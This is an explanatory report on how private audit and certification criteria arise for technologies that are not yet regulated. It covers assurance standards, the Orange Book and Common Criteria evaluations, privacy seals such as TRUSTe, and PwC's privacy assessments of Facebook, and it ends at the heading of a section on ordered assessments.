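# How audit norms for new technologies form before regulators define the criteria

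## What an assurance report is and who sets its criteria

An audit is an outsider's check on whether something meets a set of criteria. In a financial audit, the most familiar kind, an accountant compares a company's accounts with existing accounting rules. New technologies often reach customers before any regulator has written comparable rules. Buyers and investors still want an outsider to confirm that a product is safe or that a company handles data properly, so others write the criteria. Accountants, laboratories, industry bodies, large customers and insurers have written them for products and services such as software, websites and cloud services, and for sustainability reports. Some are now writing them for artificial intelligence (AI). If most of a market adopts the same criteria, they become a de facto standard, which means that no law requires them but a company that ignores them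 may lose business.

In what accountants call assurance, an independent practitioner gathers evidence about something, judges whether it meets stated criteria and signs a written conclusion for people who will rely on it. The most general rules are in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for accountants worldwide. ISAE 3000 covers every assurance engagement except audits and reviews of historical financial information. A practitioner who takes on a new subject therefore starts from it, or a national equivalent, and adds a more specific standard if one exists. Sustainability reports as a whole had no such standard until ISSA 5000, which applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026 (IAASB, 2025). The practitioner need not be an accountant, but anyone who claims to follow ISAE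 3000 must work under ethical and quality-control rules at least as demanding as the accountants' own.

### The parts of an engagement

Every assurance engagement has at least a responsible party, a practitioner and intended users. Suppose a firm stores documents for other businesses and advertises its service as secure. The firm is the responsible party because it answers for the service being examined. The practitioner examines the service and reports on it, and the customers who will read the report before handing over their documents are the intended users. A customer or investor who acts on such a report without having commissioned it is a relying party. The practitioner cannot also be the responsible party or an intended user. The storage firm may use the report too, but at least one other intended user must exist.

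The subject matter is what the engagement is about, here the firm's protection of its customers' documents. The IAASB distinguishes it from the "subject matter information", which is the result of measuring the subject matter against the criteria. An example is the firm's own statement that its controls worked from January to June. Usually the firm measures the subject matter and the practitioner checks the result, but in what the IAASB calls a direct engagement, the practitioner does both.

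Criteria are the benchmarks for the measurement. Evidence is what the practitioner collects to check the result: records, test results, answers from staff, and a written representation from management that it has handed over everything relevant. The practitioner has to judge the quantity and quality of the evidence, which the IAASB ordinarily expects to be persuasive rather than conclusive.

The IAASB calls the party that hires the practitioner the "engaging party", which may also be the responsible party. In the board's example, a company engages a practitioner to report on the company's own sustainability report. Usually, the company under examination chooses the practitioner, agrees the scope and pays the fee, and the relying parties have no say. The profession uses independence rules to address the worry that this arrangement could bias the practitioner, and researchers have run experiments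 on whether the source of the fee changes what auditors report.

### Two depths of conclusion

An assurance report's conclusion can give either reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and then gives a positive opinion: "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects", with a named law or set of criteria. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and words the conclusion negatively: "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" there was a material breach. This work may consist largely of questioning staff and looking at trends in the figures, with few or no tests of controls. The practitioner must tell readers that the assurance is substantially lower than a reasonable assurance engagement would have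 given.

Auditors call an unmodified conclusion clean. A modified conclusion is qualified (the information is right "except for" some matter), adverse (the information is pervasively wrong) or a disclaimer (the auditor declines to give a conclusion).

American accountants call the deeper engagement an examination and the lighter one a review. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) is rewriting its rules for both. If adopted, the changes would take effect in June 2029, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes*. One proposal would use two technical phrases to help readers tell an examination of sustainability information from a review. The GAO (2026), which audits the US government for Congress, replied that it did not believe users would notice the difference between the phrases, although the rest of the report should make the type of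 engagement clear. A customer skimming a supplier's report is therefore unlikely to tell the two apart from the phrases alone.

### Certification, accreditation, inspection and consultancy

Certificates come from a separate tradition, built around the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO (2020) groups testing, inspection and certification as "conformity assessment". It defines attestation as the issue of any statement that someone has demonstrated conformity with specified requirements. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary page from a European data-infrastructure project, reproduces that definition and ISO's note that such a statement does not by itself provide a legal guarantee. Accountants also use the word "attestation", but more narrowly, for their own engagements that end in a signed report.

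ISO defines certification as "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons" (quoted in the IAF's *What is certification?*, 2021). A certification body checks an organisation or product against a published standard and issues a certificate. Many of the best-known certificates are for management-system standards, such as ISO 9001 for quality or ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. These standards cover how an organisation runs its processes, so certification to them does not measure how its product performs.

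An accreditation body examines laboratories and certification bodies, and recognises those that are competent to do a given kind of check. The clients of an accredited certifier have not themselves passed that examination. Inspection is narrower than accreditation or certification. An inspector decides whether a particular item, such as a lift or a shipment, meets requirements at the time of the inspection.

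Consultancy can involve the same people and much of the same work as assurance, but the consultant works only for the client's benefit and agrees the scope with the client. The boundary matters because a consultant's report can look like assurance. *AT Section 101* is a US attestation standard that originated with the AICPA and that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) maintains for the auditors it supervises. Under it, an accountant hired solely to help a company improve its privacy controls should not issue a report expressing assurance that the controls work. Omitting the sentence about attestation standards from an otherwise similar report does not make it acceptable, since readers may still mistake it for an assurance report.

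In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the practitioner carries out specified tests and lists the findings without drawing an overall conclusion. US accountants count this as attestation, but the IAASB does not count it as assurance.

### When criteria are suitable

A practitioner should not accept an assurance engagement unless the criteria are suitable, and the IAASB sets five tests:

- Relevance: the criteria produce information that helps users make decisions.
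- Completeness: they omit no factor that could reasonably affect those decisions.
- Reliability: different practitioners, in similar circumstances, would get reasonably consistent results.
- Neutrality: the resulting information is free from bias.
- Understandability: users can understand the resulting information.

For the storage firm, a criterion that staff access be "appropriate" would be unreliable, because two practitioners could read the same access list and disagree. Criteria that covered passwords but ignored former employees' accounts would probably be incomplete.

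In the US, the PCAOB text has four tests for criteria: relevance, completeness, objectivity (in place of neutrality) and measurability (in place of reliability). It has no separate test of understandability. The AICPA's own rules use the same four tests, according to *Introduction to Sustainability Examination and Review Engagements* (2018), a chapter of an AICPA guide. The chapter also discusses the statement "we provide a safe working environment", which is very close to a claim of being "secure". A practitioner can examine that statement only if the company can spell out the criteria behind it and those criteria permit consistent evaluation.

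These tests rule out bad criteria, but more than one set can pass them. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, gives the example of customer satisfaction. One company might count complaints resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction, while another might count repeat purchases over the next three months. Both measures can be suitable, and they can produce different results for the same business.

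ICAEW warns that even a well-known standard such as ISO/IEC 27001 is not suitable as a basis for assurance until somebody converts it into control objectives specific to the organisation. A law can also be unsuitable on its own. ICAEW suggests asking whether two materially different accounts of the same facts could both count as properly prepared under the law. If they could, the law is probably too vague, and management has to write a "basis of preparation" explaining how it applied the law to its own business. The practitioner then reports against the law and management's document together, so the audited company may write part of the criteria even when a law exists.

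### One claim, three clean reports

The storage firm now wants a report to support the word "secure". That word is too vague to be a criterion, so the firm needs a narrower one. Three candidates follow, each with the conclusion a practitioner might sign.

| Criteria | Practitioner's work | Clean conclusion | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written policy exists | Reads the policy and the minutes in which directors approved it | In our opinion, the firm had an approved security policy on 30 June | Nobody follows it |
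| Staff followed the policy for six months | Samples records, for example of how quickly departing employees lost access | In our opinion, the firm complied with its policy, in all material respects, from 1 January to 30 June | The policy overlooks the weakness an attacker would use |
| An attack test failed | Has specialists try for two weeks, under agreed rules, to reach customers' documents | In our opinion, the testers obtained no customer document under the agreed conditions | The firm has no working policy, or an attack outside the agreed rules would succeed |

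All three conclusions can be correct at once, and the firm could earn the policy report in the same week that it failed the attack test. A higher level of assurance does not solve this problem. A practitioner may need only an afternoon to reach reasonable assurance that a document exists. A reader who ranks reports by level of assurance would place that report above a limited assurance report on six months of practice, though the limited assurance report is far more informative about the risk.

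The profession has rules against the worst uses of this freedom. The IAASB treats criteria written for a single engagement as unsuitable if the result misleads the intended users, and a policy report headed "secure" probably would. Practitioners are also supposed to consider what the client has left out. The AICPA chapter says a company may have chosen particular indicators, instead of its whole sustainability report, to get a favourable result. The storage firm could do the same by confining the engagement to its newest data centre. But applying these rules depends on the professional judgment of a practitioner hired by the firm.

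### Who writes criteria, and how they come to bind

Where no regulator has written criteria, ISAE 3000 allows them to come from a recognised body of experts that follows a transparent process, a group that follows no such process, a scholarly book or journal, a business that sells them, or whoever drafts them for one engagement. In practice, the possible writers include accountancy bodies, standards organisations, trade associations, laboratories, insurers, large buyers, audit firms and the audited company itself.

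Who wrote the criteria affects how closely the practitioner must check that they are suitable. Criteria set in law, or issued by a recognised body with a transparent process, are presumed suitable so long as they are relevant to what users need. The American accounting profession goes further and treats criteria as suitable by definition if they come from a body designated by the council of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020), the basis of the SOC 2 reports that cloud companies buy, invoke that rule. An AICPA committee wrote them after public consultation. The consultation is a safeguard, but the same profession writes the criteria, declares them suitable and sells the examinations.

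Under the PCAOB's text, the responsible party or the client selects the criteria, regardless of who wrote them. The IAASB considers an engagement more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users helped select the criteria, but it does not require this.

Criteria of this kind bind nobody at first. They acquire force by six main routes:

- Contract: a customer makes a clean report a condition of the deal. The customer can also waive it.
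- Procurement: a government or large company puts the same demand into its standard purchasing terms, so that every bidder faces it.
- Market access: a gatekeeper, meaning a body that can shut a firm out of a market, refuses entry to firms without an acceptable audit.
- Insurance: an insurer makes the audit a condition of cover, or charges more without it.
- Court use: a judge deciding whether a firm took reasonable care looks at what published criteria would have had it do. This route operates after the harm.
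- Incorporation into law: a legislature or regulator adopts the criteria by name, or gives legal credit to firms that follow them. The European Union does the latter with harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, compliance with it gives a presumption of conformity with the law.

### Checkbox compliance

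Each of these routes gives a company a reason to want the report, whether or not the work behind it does any good. Checkbox compliance means meeting the letter of audit criteria without reducing the risk the audit is meant to address. The storage firm would be practicing it if its directors approved a security policy to obtain a report and the staff carried on as before.

In checkbox compliance, the report is accurate and the problem is in the criteria or the scope. If the directors had never approved the policy and the practitioner signed anyway, the firm would have failed the criteria and the report would be false, which points to poor auditing or fraud instead. The two problems can occur together, but better supervision of auditors would help with false reports and do little about accurate reports that use the wrong criteria or scope.

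A single break-in does not show that an audit failed to improve a firm's security, because good security makes breaches less likely but does not rule them out. The best evidence comes from comparing the same firms before and after an audit, or similar firms with and without one. Such comparisons are hard to make, so it is often necessary to rely on weaker signs that audits are not improving security: criteria that a company can satisfy with documents alone, near-identical reports on different companies, a scope that leaves out the riskiest part of the business, or failures that outsiders keep finding while the reports stay clean. A pass rate close to 100% is another sign, but it should be interpreted with some caution because companies may fix their problems before the auditor signs.

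## Software: government evaluation criteria and vendor-paid laboratories

The first formal criteria for judging the security of commercial computer systems came from a customer, the US Department of Defense. By the late 1960s the department was moving to computers that many people used at once, and it wanted some of them to hold classified information. An expert panel reported in 1970 that existing technology could not protect secrets from uncleared users of the same machine. The department spent most of the next decade paying researchers and contractors to build secure systems, then decided instead to publish criteria that commercial manufacturers could meet. Lipner (2015), who reviewed the criteria in draft and later led Microsoft's secure-development programme, recounts this history in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*.

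### The Orange Book

The Department of Defense published its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book after the colour of the cover, in August 1983 and later reissued them as a military standard (Department of Defense, 1985). Ross Anderson's *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), a chapter of a security engineering textbook, sets out the requirements for each class of system. In the C classes, the owner of a file decides who may read it. From B1 upwards, the system also labels information as Secret or Top Secret and enforces those labels whatever the owner wants.

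| Class | Main demands, each class adding to the one before |
|---|---|
| D | None: the class is for products that went through evaluation and failed to reach a higher class |
| C1 | Users can protect their files from one another |
| C2 | Individual logins, a log of users' actions, and no leftover data from deleted files |
| B1 | Labels on information, with compulsory access rules |
| B2 | A search for hidden channels that could leak data, and severe penetration testing |
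| B3 | A security core that resists tampering and is small enough to analyse fully |
| A1 | Formal (mathematical) verification of the design |

A centre inside the National Security Agency (NSA) carried out the evaluations at taxpayers' expense. Anderson and Fuloria's *Certification and Evaluation* reports that a vendor needed a government sponsor to enter the process and that an evaluation often took two to three years. The government would itself rely on the products, so its evaluators had little reason to be lenient.

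Evaluators still had trouble applying the criteria consistently. Class C2 required access controls on "named objects", and vendors and evaluators disagreed over whether these included the channels through which programs exchange messages. The evaluators settled such questions by issuing interpretations, which vendors found opaque and one-sided. An early draft of the criteria had named IBM's RACF security software as a candidate for C2, but RACF earned only C1 in 1984, apparently because it did not ensure that new files were free of deleted data. IBM's engineers thought this safeguard would slow the system too much.

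Evaluators also began to demand detailed design documents for the lower evaluation classes, although the Orange Book required little. Vendors hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but went unused by the vendors' own developers. This is close to checkbox compliance, and it arose even though the evaluators had no client to please.

The department had expected vendors to start at C2 and move up to higher ratings. Lipner's yearly figures total 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, of which 60 were in C2 or B1 and only four in A1. Few customers wanted the compulsory labels, and Digital Equipment, a major manufacturer, cancelled its high-security system in 1990 for lack of a market. A 1987 policy requiring C2 systems for national security information did bring in more products for evaluation. Lipner credits the Orange Book with making vendors take notice of security, but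 judges that its costs outweighed its benefits because the government was too small a customer to change how vendors built products.

### From ITSEC to the Common Criteria

The NSA's centre accepted only American vendors, so other governments set up their own schemes. Several European countries shared the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC), under which government laboratories handled only the highest evaluation levels. At the other levels, the vendor paid a commercial laboratory that the government regulated. A company selling in both the United States and Europe needed two evaluations. During the 1990s the governments merged their schemes into the Common Criteria, now the international standard ISO/IEC 15408, and kept the European practice of having vendors pay the laboratories.

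A Common Criteria evaluation has five main steps:

1. Someone writes a protection profile, which is a set of security requirements for a class of product, such as operating systems or smartcards. Anyone can propose one, including a vendor.
2. The vendor supplies a security target. This document describes the particular product, marks which parts are under evaluation and lists assumptions about how customers will use it. A vendor can write one without following any profile, and then it has largely written its own criteria.
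3. The vendor chooses an evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7. The level indicates how deeply the evaluators will look. EAL1 requires functional testing, while EAL7 requires a formally verified design.
4. The vendor hires a licensed laboratory, which studies the documents, tests the product and writes a report.
5. A national authority reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, which the other participating countries recognise, at least at the lower levels.

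The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) is the authority in the United States. Government rules require evaluated products on networks that carry sensitive information, but Jackson (2007) reported in *The Common Criteria* that agencies had found the requirement fairly easy to evade. A vendor whose competitors have no certificate may gain little by getting one, and a vendor with a cheap product may settle for the lowest level. Of the 186 American-validated products on a 2007 list, 90 were at EAL2 and only five were above EAL4.

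### What the Windows 2000 certificate covered

Microsoft spent three years and millions of dollars on the evaluation of Windows 2000, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows 2000 Achieves Common Criteria Security Certification* (2002). Windows 2000 received its EAL4 certificate in October 2002, and Microsoft (2002) presented the certificate to customers as evidence of its "ongoing commitment to deliver more secure systems".

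The limits are in SAIC's *Windows 2000 Security Target* (2002). SAIC, a government contractor, prepared that document for Microsoft, and its laboratory then evaluated Windows against it. The evaluation left out e-mail services, web-based applications and firewall functions. It covered one service pack with one additional patch, so a customer who installed later security updates was no longer running the version that SAIC had examined. The target also contained these assumptions:

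- Every other system that Windows communicates with is under the same management and follows the same security policy.
- Authorised users cooperate, in a "benign environment".
- Administrators are not careless, negligent or hostile.

The first assumption rules out an ordinary internet connection. The NSA, not Microsoft, set these conditions in a protection profile it wrote in 1999. They make sense for a closed government network, but a business that connected the same software to the internet did not meet them.

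Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, summarized the profile as "Don't hook this to the Internet, don't run e-mail". In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, he conceded that no more complete profile for operating systems existed and that commercial Unix-type systems were no better. But his claim that an EAL4 evaluation need not examine the software at all is hard to reconcile with the National Information Assurance Partnership's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002). SAIC's evaluators ran Microsoft's entire automated test suite on five configurations and added tests of their own. The evaluation's assumptions and exclusions are a stronger objection, because more testing within the same scope would not have removed them.

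NIAP also ruled on two places where Windows did not meet the literal wording of the profile. In the first, the profile listed two ways of selecting security records for review, and Windows offered only one. NIAP decided that the profile's writers had meant "either", which may well be right. In the second, it accepted the vendor's argument after "considerable discussion". The vendor and the laboratory were on the same side in both cases, whereas Orange Book vendors had argued against their evaluators.

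### The case against vendor-paid laboratories

Anderson calls vendor-arranged evaluation a "pernicious innovation". A vendor prefers a laboratory that asks few questions, charges little and finishes quickly, and it can switch laboratories to get one. Shapiro described vendors "walking down the street to a second evaluator" when the first would not give them what they wanted, in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007).

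The scheme's designers had foreseen this. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson explain in *How Certification Systems Fail* (2012) that a government body must approve the laboratory's findings and can revoke its licence. They knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, and laboratories with high standards complained to them of losing business. This evidence is testimony rather than a measured comparison of laboratories, but a penalty with no known use is unlikely to deter them.

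Governments may also have reasons to avoid a dispute. In the late 1990s, Britain and Germany objected that French proposals for digital tachographs, which record truck drivers' hours, were insecure. French interests wrote a protection profile that suited their industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. Britain then had to accept the French design or cast doubt on its own laboratories, and Anderson and Fuloria report that it accepted the design.

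In another British case, banks were using card terminals described as "Common Criteria evaluated", under a profile that required tampering to cost an attacker at least $25,000. Murdoch and two colleagues found that they could tap one model with a paperclip through a small hole in the case. A licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminal, but no authority had certified it. The banks' trade association kept the report and the laboratory's name confidential, and GCHQ, the British agency responsible for the scheme, disclaimed responsibility because nobody had applied to it for a certificate.

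Defenders reply that critics expect too much of a certificate. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, complained that people routinely overstate what an assurance level implies about security. NIAP warned buyers that the level alone does not show how robust a product is. Its director in 2007, Audrey Dale, said the agency was working to speed up evaluations and had already allowed vendors to submit only the changes in a new release. The defenders are right about the misreading, but to avoid it a buyer has to study a long technical document, and many buyers look for a certificate because they cannot assess the product themselves.

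Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, matched more than 5,000 Common Criteria certificates with the US government's database of known vulnerabilities. They excluded smartcards because that industry seldom reports flaws there. Among the other products, a higher assurance level had no significant link with the number of vulnerabilities disclosed while the certificate was valid (a rank correlation of −0.02, where zero means no relationship), but it was associated with less severe vulnerabilities (−0.28). The study had no comparison group of uncertified products, and products at high levels may differ in other ways, so it cannot establish whether evaluation made products safer. It does give buyers a reason not to assume that a product certified at EAL4 has fewer vulnerabilities than one certified at EAL2.

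The researchers also read 25 updates that vendors had filed after a vulnerability appeared in a certified product. Several vendors argued that the flaw lay outside the evaluated scope and gave their reasons in a non-public document. A follow-up study, *Chain of trust* (2024), found that some vendors responded to a vulnerability by narrowing the certificate's scope instead of fixing the problem. *Chain of trust* accepts that narrowing the scope can be justified, for instance when a component cannot receive updates.

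### Fixed profiles in place of assurance levels

By 2005 some of the national authorities doubted the evaluation process. Independent researchers had been finding flaws in commercial software since the late 1990s, and evaluated products did no better than others. According to Lipner, the member countries eventually concluded that detailed examination, and the design documents it required, brought no benefit. They switched to narrow profiles that specify particular security features and the tests for each. In 2014 the US authority stated that broad evaluation of operating systems, the original purpose of the Orange Book, did not improve security enough to justify its cost.

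Under the new approach, vendors no longer compete over assurance levels, and every product of a given type faces the same tests. This should make results more consistent between laboratories, but a fixed test finds only what its writers thought of. The alternative is an open-ended search for exploitable weaknesses. *Reflections on security assurance*, from atsec, a company that runs an evaluation laboratory, describes this search as more flexible but requiring more evidence from the vendor and more skill from the evaluator.

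Control over the profile also matters more when everyone has to use it. From 2015, companies, governments and academics began writing "collaborative" profiles together, partly to stop firms from using evaluations against their competitors. Anderson argues that outside Europe, vendors captured this process too, and cites certified fax machines that work as fax machines should but do not encrypt faxes. European smartcard vendors kept using the older assurance levels.

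### Evidence about process in place of evidence about the product

Much of the evidence in a Common Criteria evaluation concerns how the vendor developed the product. According to Janovsky and colleagues, the main assumption is that a correct process will most likely lead to a secure product. Buyers had practical reasons to accept this. Vendors kept their source code secret, so customers could not inspect it. Software also changes with every release, while a development process can stay the same for years. Anyone commissioning new software also has to choose a contractor before there is a product to test.

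The Department of Defense faced this last difficulty with its own contractors and funded the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University to find a way to compare them. The institute published the Capability Maturity Model in 1991. Assessors interview staff and read project records, then place the organisation on one of five levels. At level 1, success depends on individual effort. A level 2 organisation manages its projects well enough to repeat earlier successes, and at level 3 all projects follow a documented common process. At level 4 the organisation also measures the process and its results, and at level 5 it uses those measurements to keep improving.

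In Britain, many software firms instead sought certificates for ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management systems. Auditors used to factories did not always understand programming, so in the early 1990s the government and the industry backed a scheme called TickIT. It provided guidance on applying ISO 9001 to software and a register of auditors with relevant experience. Neither a TickIT certificate nor a maturity level required a test of the product. The same is true of other management-system certificates, including those for the AI standard ISO/IEC 42001.

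There is some evidence that good process leads to better software. Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort in Software Product Development*, studied 30 products from one large information technology company. Products developed at higher maturity levels had fewer defects, and the reduction in repairs saved more effort than the more mature process added. The study supports the idea behind the model, but it is weaker support for choosing between suppliers by their ratings, because all the products came from one company, and a firm that wants a rating only to win contracts may not change how its programmers work.

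### Certification and the law in 2026

The European Union has brought the Common Criteria into its own law. Its scheme, the EUCC, has applied since 27 February 2025 and replaces member states' national schemes. Certificates come at two levels, "substantial" and "high", depending on how capable an attacker the laboratory has to consider. Certification is voluntary unless another law requires it, and a vendor that obtains a certificate must keep managing vulnerabilities.

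The Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is compulsory and much broader. It covers most hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network. Manufacturers may not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and they must supply security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. The type of product determines who checks compliance:

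- For most products, manufacturers assess themselves.
- For "important" products in class I, which include operating systems and browsers, manufacturers may assess themselves only if they apply harmonised standards, EU common specifications or a suitable EU certification scheme. Otherwise they need an outside assessor.
- For "important" products in class II, such as firewalls, manufacturers need an outside assessment or a suitable EU certificate.
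- For "critical" products, such as smartcards, the European Commission can make an EU certificate compulsory. Until it does, the class II rules apply.

The act entered into force on 10 December 2024 and applies in stages. The rules for appointing outside assessors took effect on 11 June 2026, and the duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities on 11 September 2026. Most other obligations, including the conformity checks, start on 11 December 2027. Where the act requires an outside assessor, the manufacturer will still choose and pay it.

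## Online privacy: seals and ordered assessments

In the late 1990s the United States had no general law on what a website could do with its visitors' personal information. Congress and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, were considering whether one was needed. Meanwhile, two organisations offered privacy seals, badges that websites could display on their registration or checkout pages. TRUSTe began in 1997 as a non-profit co-founded by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. BBBOnLine belonged to the Better Business Bureaus, a network of local organisations that handle complaints about businesses.

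Benjamin Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared the rules of TRUSTe and BBBOnLine. TRUSTe initially required only a privacy policy. Later, it required sites to certify their own practices, disclose what information they collected and how they used it, and take part in its complaints process. BBBOnLine had about three dozen rules on policies and practices, and it admitted only members of a local Better Business Bureau with a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Websites paid up to $7,999 a year for TRUSTe's seal and up to $7,000 for BBBOnLine's.

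The seals also gave industry an argument against legislation. The companies that backed TRUSTe preferred private certification to the regulation the FTC was threatening, and in 1999 the FTC endorsed seals as an alternative to a comprehensive law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation told the FTC that year that it was time to move away from strict self-regulation. In 2000, after finding seals on only about 8% of a random sample of busy sites, the FTC asked Congress for a privacy law, but Congress did not pass one. TRUSTe still gained a legal role. The 1998 children's online privacy law gives legal credit to websites that follow an FTC-approved industry programme, and the FTC approved TRUSTe's in 2001, according to JD Supra's *FTC Challenges Privacy Self-Regulation*.

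TRUSTe rarely penalised its members, revoking two certificates in its first ten years. It concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 required a member to change anything. In 2004 it investigated Gratis Internet, a company that offered free gifts, and cleared it. New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold the details of 7.2 million users despite promising not to. TRUSTe's terms also forbade visitors from relying on its certifications.

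### Edelman's test of the seals

Edelman, then at Harvard Business School, also tested whether sites with seals were safer. A seal is good news about a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold one than untrustworthy sites are:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

If the inequality is reversed, a visitor who sees a seal should trust the site less. Edelman expected this result because of adverse selection, the economists' term for a market that attracts the worst candidates most strongly. A dishonest site has a lot to gain from a seal if the certifier does not look closely.

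The data covered about half a million of the most visited websites, as ranked by a large American internet provider. Edelman matched them with the seal programmes' member lists and with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. The software entered a new e-mail address into each form it found and counted the messages that followed. It used separate virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware. Other tests looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites. Edelman treated sites that failed these tests as untrustworthy.

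| Seal | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy, with the seal | Untrustworthy, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) | 2.5% |

Untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely as trustworthy ones to hold a TRUSTe seal (about 0.38% against 0.17%). The association remained after Edelman controlled for a site's traffic and its type of address (.com or .org, for example). It was weaker but still statistically significant among sites that offered downloads or e-mail forms. This suggests that the association can't be fully explained by TRUSTe's members running complicated sites, which could fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways.

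TRUSTe's membership also appeared to get worse over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. However, Edelman had no ratings from earlier years and had to assume that a site rated untrustworthy at the time of the study had always been untrustworthy.

The study was also limited because SiteAdvisor did not measure privacy, and neither seal had rules on downloads or the volume of e-mail, so a site could fail SiteAdvisor's tests while meeting every TRUSTe requirement. Edelman replied that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good practice. He disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy, but conceded that its own programme would err in the other direction. It added that some of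 the bad sites Edelman had named were no longer members. The TRUSTe group had only 50 bad sites, so a few corrections would noticeably change the rate, but about half of the 50 would have to be mistakes to bring it down to that of uncertified sites.

The favourable result for BBBOnLine is less certain. It rests on three bad sites and is not statistically significant, and the estimate is negative in Edelman's table for the more complicated sites. Edelman attributed the low rate of bad sites to BBBOnLine's detailed checks on applicants. The checks were slow, and BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications. It had issued only 631 certificates and closed its privacy programme to new applicants before the study was published, while TRUSTe continued its own. *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* points out that a certifier collects a fee for each certificate and nothing for turning an applicant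 away.

### The FTC's case against TRUSTe

In November 2014 the FTC announced a settlement with TRUSTe. The agency alleged that TRUSTe had promised to recertify its members every year but had skipped the review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. It also alleged that TRUSTe had misrepresented itself as a non-profit. According to PNRC's *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014), TRUSTe replied that the missed reviews were less than 10% of those scheduled and involved clients on multi-year contracts, most of whom it had reviewed every other year. The FTC (2015) made the settlement order final the following March.

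TRUSTe paid $200,000. MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC* reported that consumer groups called this far too low to deter anyone, but the FTC answered that it was a significant portion of the fees TRUSTe had received for the missing reviews. By that reasoning, TRUSTe gave up only part of what it had earned from the violation. The order also required more detailed reports on the children's programme. Inside Privacy's *FTC Alleges TRUSTe's Certified Privacy Seals Misled Consumers* noted that the order did not address what should happen to the companies whose seals TRUSTe had failed to review.

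The FTC charged that TRUSTe had not done the work it advertised. That charge would not have applied to a certifier that reviewed every member on time, even against very weak criteria.

### PwC's assessments of Facebook

By then the FTC was itself relying on private reviewers. When it settled privacy cases against Google in 2011 and Facebook in 2012, it required each company to run a "comprehensive privacy program" and have an outside professional assess it every two years. The FTC described these assessments to a privacy group as "biennial privacy audits". Facebook's assessor had to use procedures "generally accepted in the profession", explain why the company's controls were appropriate, and certify that they gave reasonable assurance of protecting users' information. The Facebook order did not set more specific criteria.

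Facebook hired PwC, one of the Big Four accountancy networks. Facebook (2015) told FTC staff that nine "assertions", supported by 61 controls, defined its privacy programme. Facebook's managers wrote these statements about what the programme did, and PwC used them as its criteria. PwC then tested the controls and gave an opinion on whether they were effective. Its conclusion therefore depended on management's view of which risks mattered and which controls would address them.

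In 2015, FTC staff asked that PwC verify how far its assessment covered the companies Facebook had bought. PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, which it called "our client", and left Facebook to forward it. The assessment excluded acquired companies that still operated independently, except where they used Facebook's own controls.

PwC's report for February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that the controls were effective. During that period, Facebook was dealing with what became the Cambridge Analytica scandal. A researcher had used an app to collect data about people who installed it and their Facebook friends, and sold information on tens of millions of users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook knew of the sale by December 2015, according to a complaint by the US securities regulator, the SEC (2019). Journalists and a former employee of the consultancy revealed its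 scale to the public in March 2018.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) alleges failures in the controls that the assessments described. Facebook had claimed in the assessment reports that it could detect serious misuse by app developers. But it generally did not screen developers before giving them data, beyond having them agree to its terms. An automated tool checked that each app had a working link to a privacy policy, but nobody checked whether the policy met Facebook's rules. When Facebook caught a developer breaking the rules, it based the penalty partly on how much money the developer brought in, and it did not tell PwC that it did this.

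PwC has some excuse, because its client withheld important information. But an assessor that compared a sample of enforcement decisions might have noticed that similar violations led to different penalties. PwC would have had a reason to make that comparison if the criteria had required consistent enforcement.

PwC's next report, in June 2019, reached the opposite conclusion, finding that Facebook had no appropriate procedure for handling privacy incidents, including misuse of data by third parties. PwC could not complete the work but wrote that it would have found the controls ineffective if it had, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. By then the FTC had been investigating Facebook for more than a year. An assessor under the 2012 order could evidently report failure, but PwC did so only after outsiders had exposed it.

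### The dispute over ordered assessments

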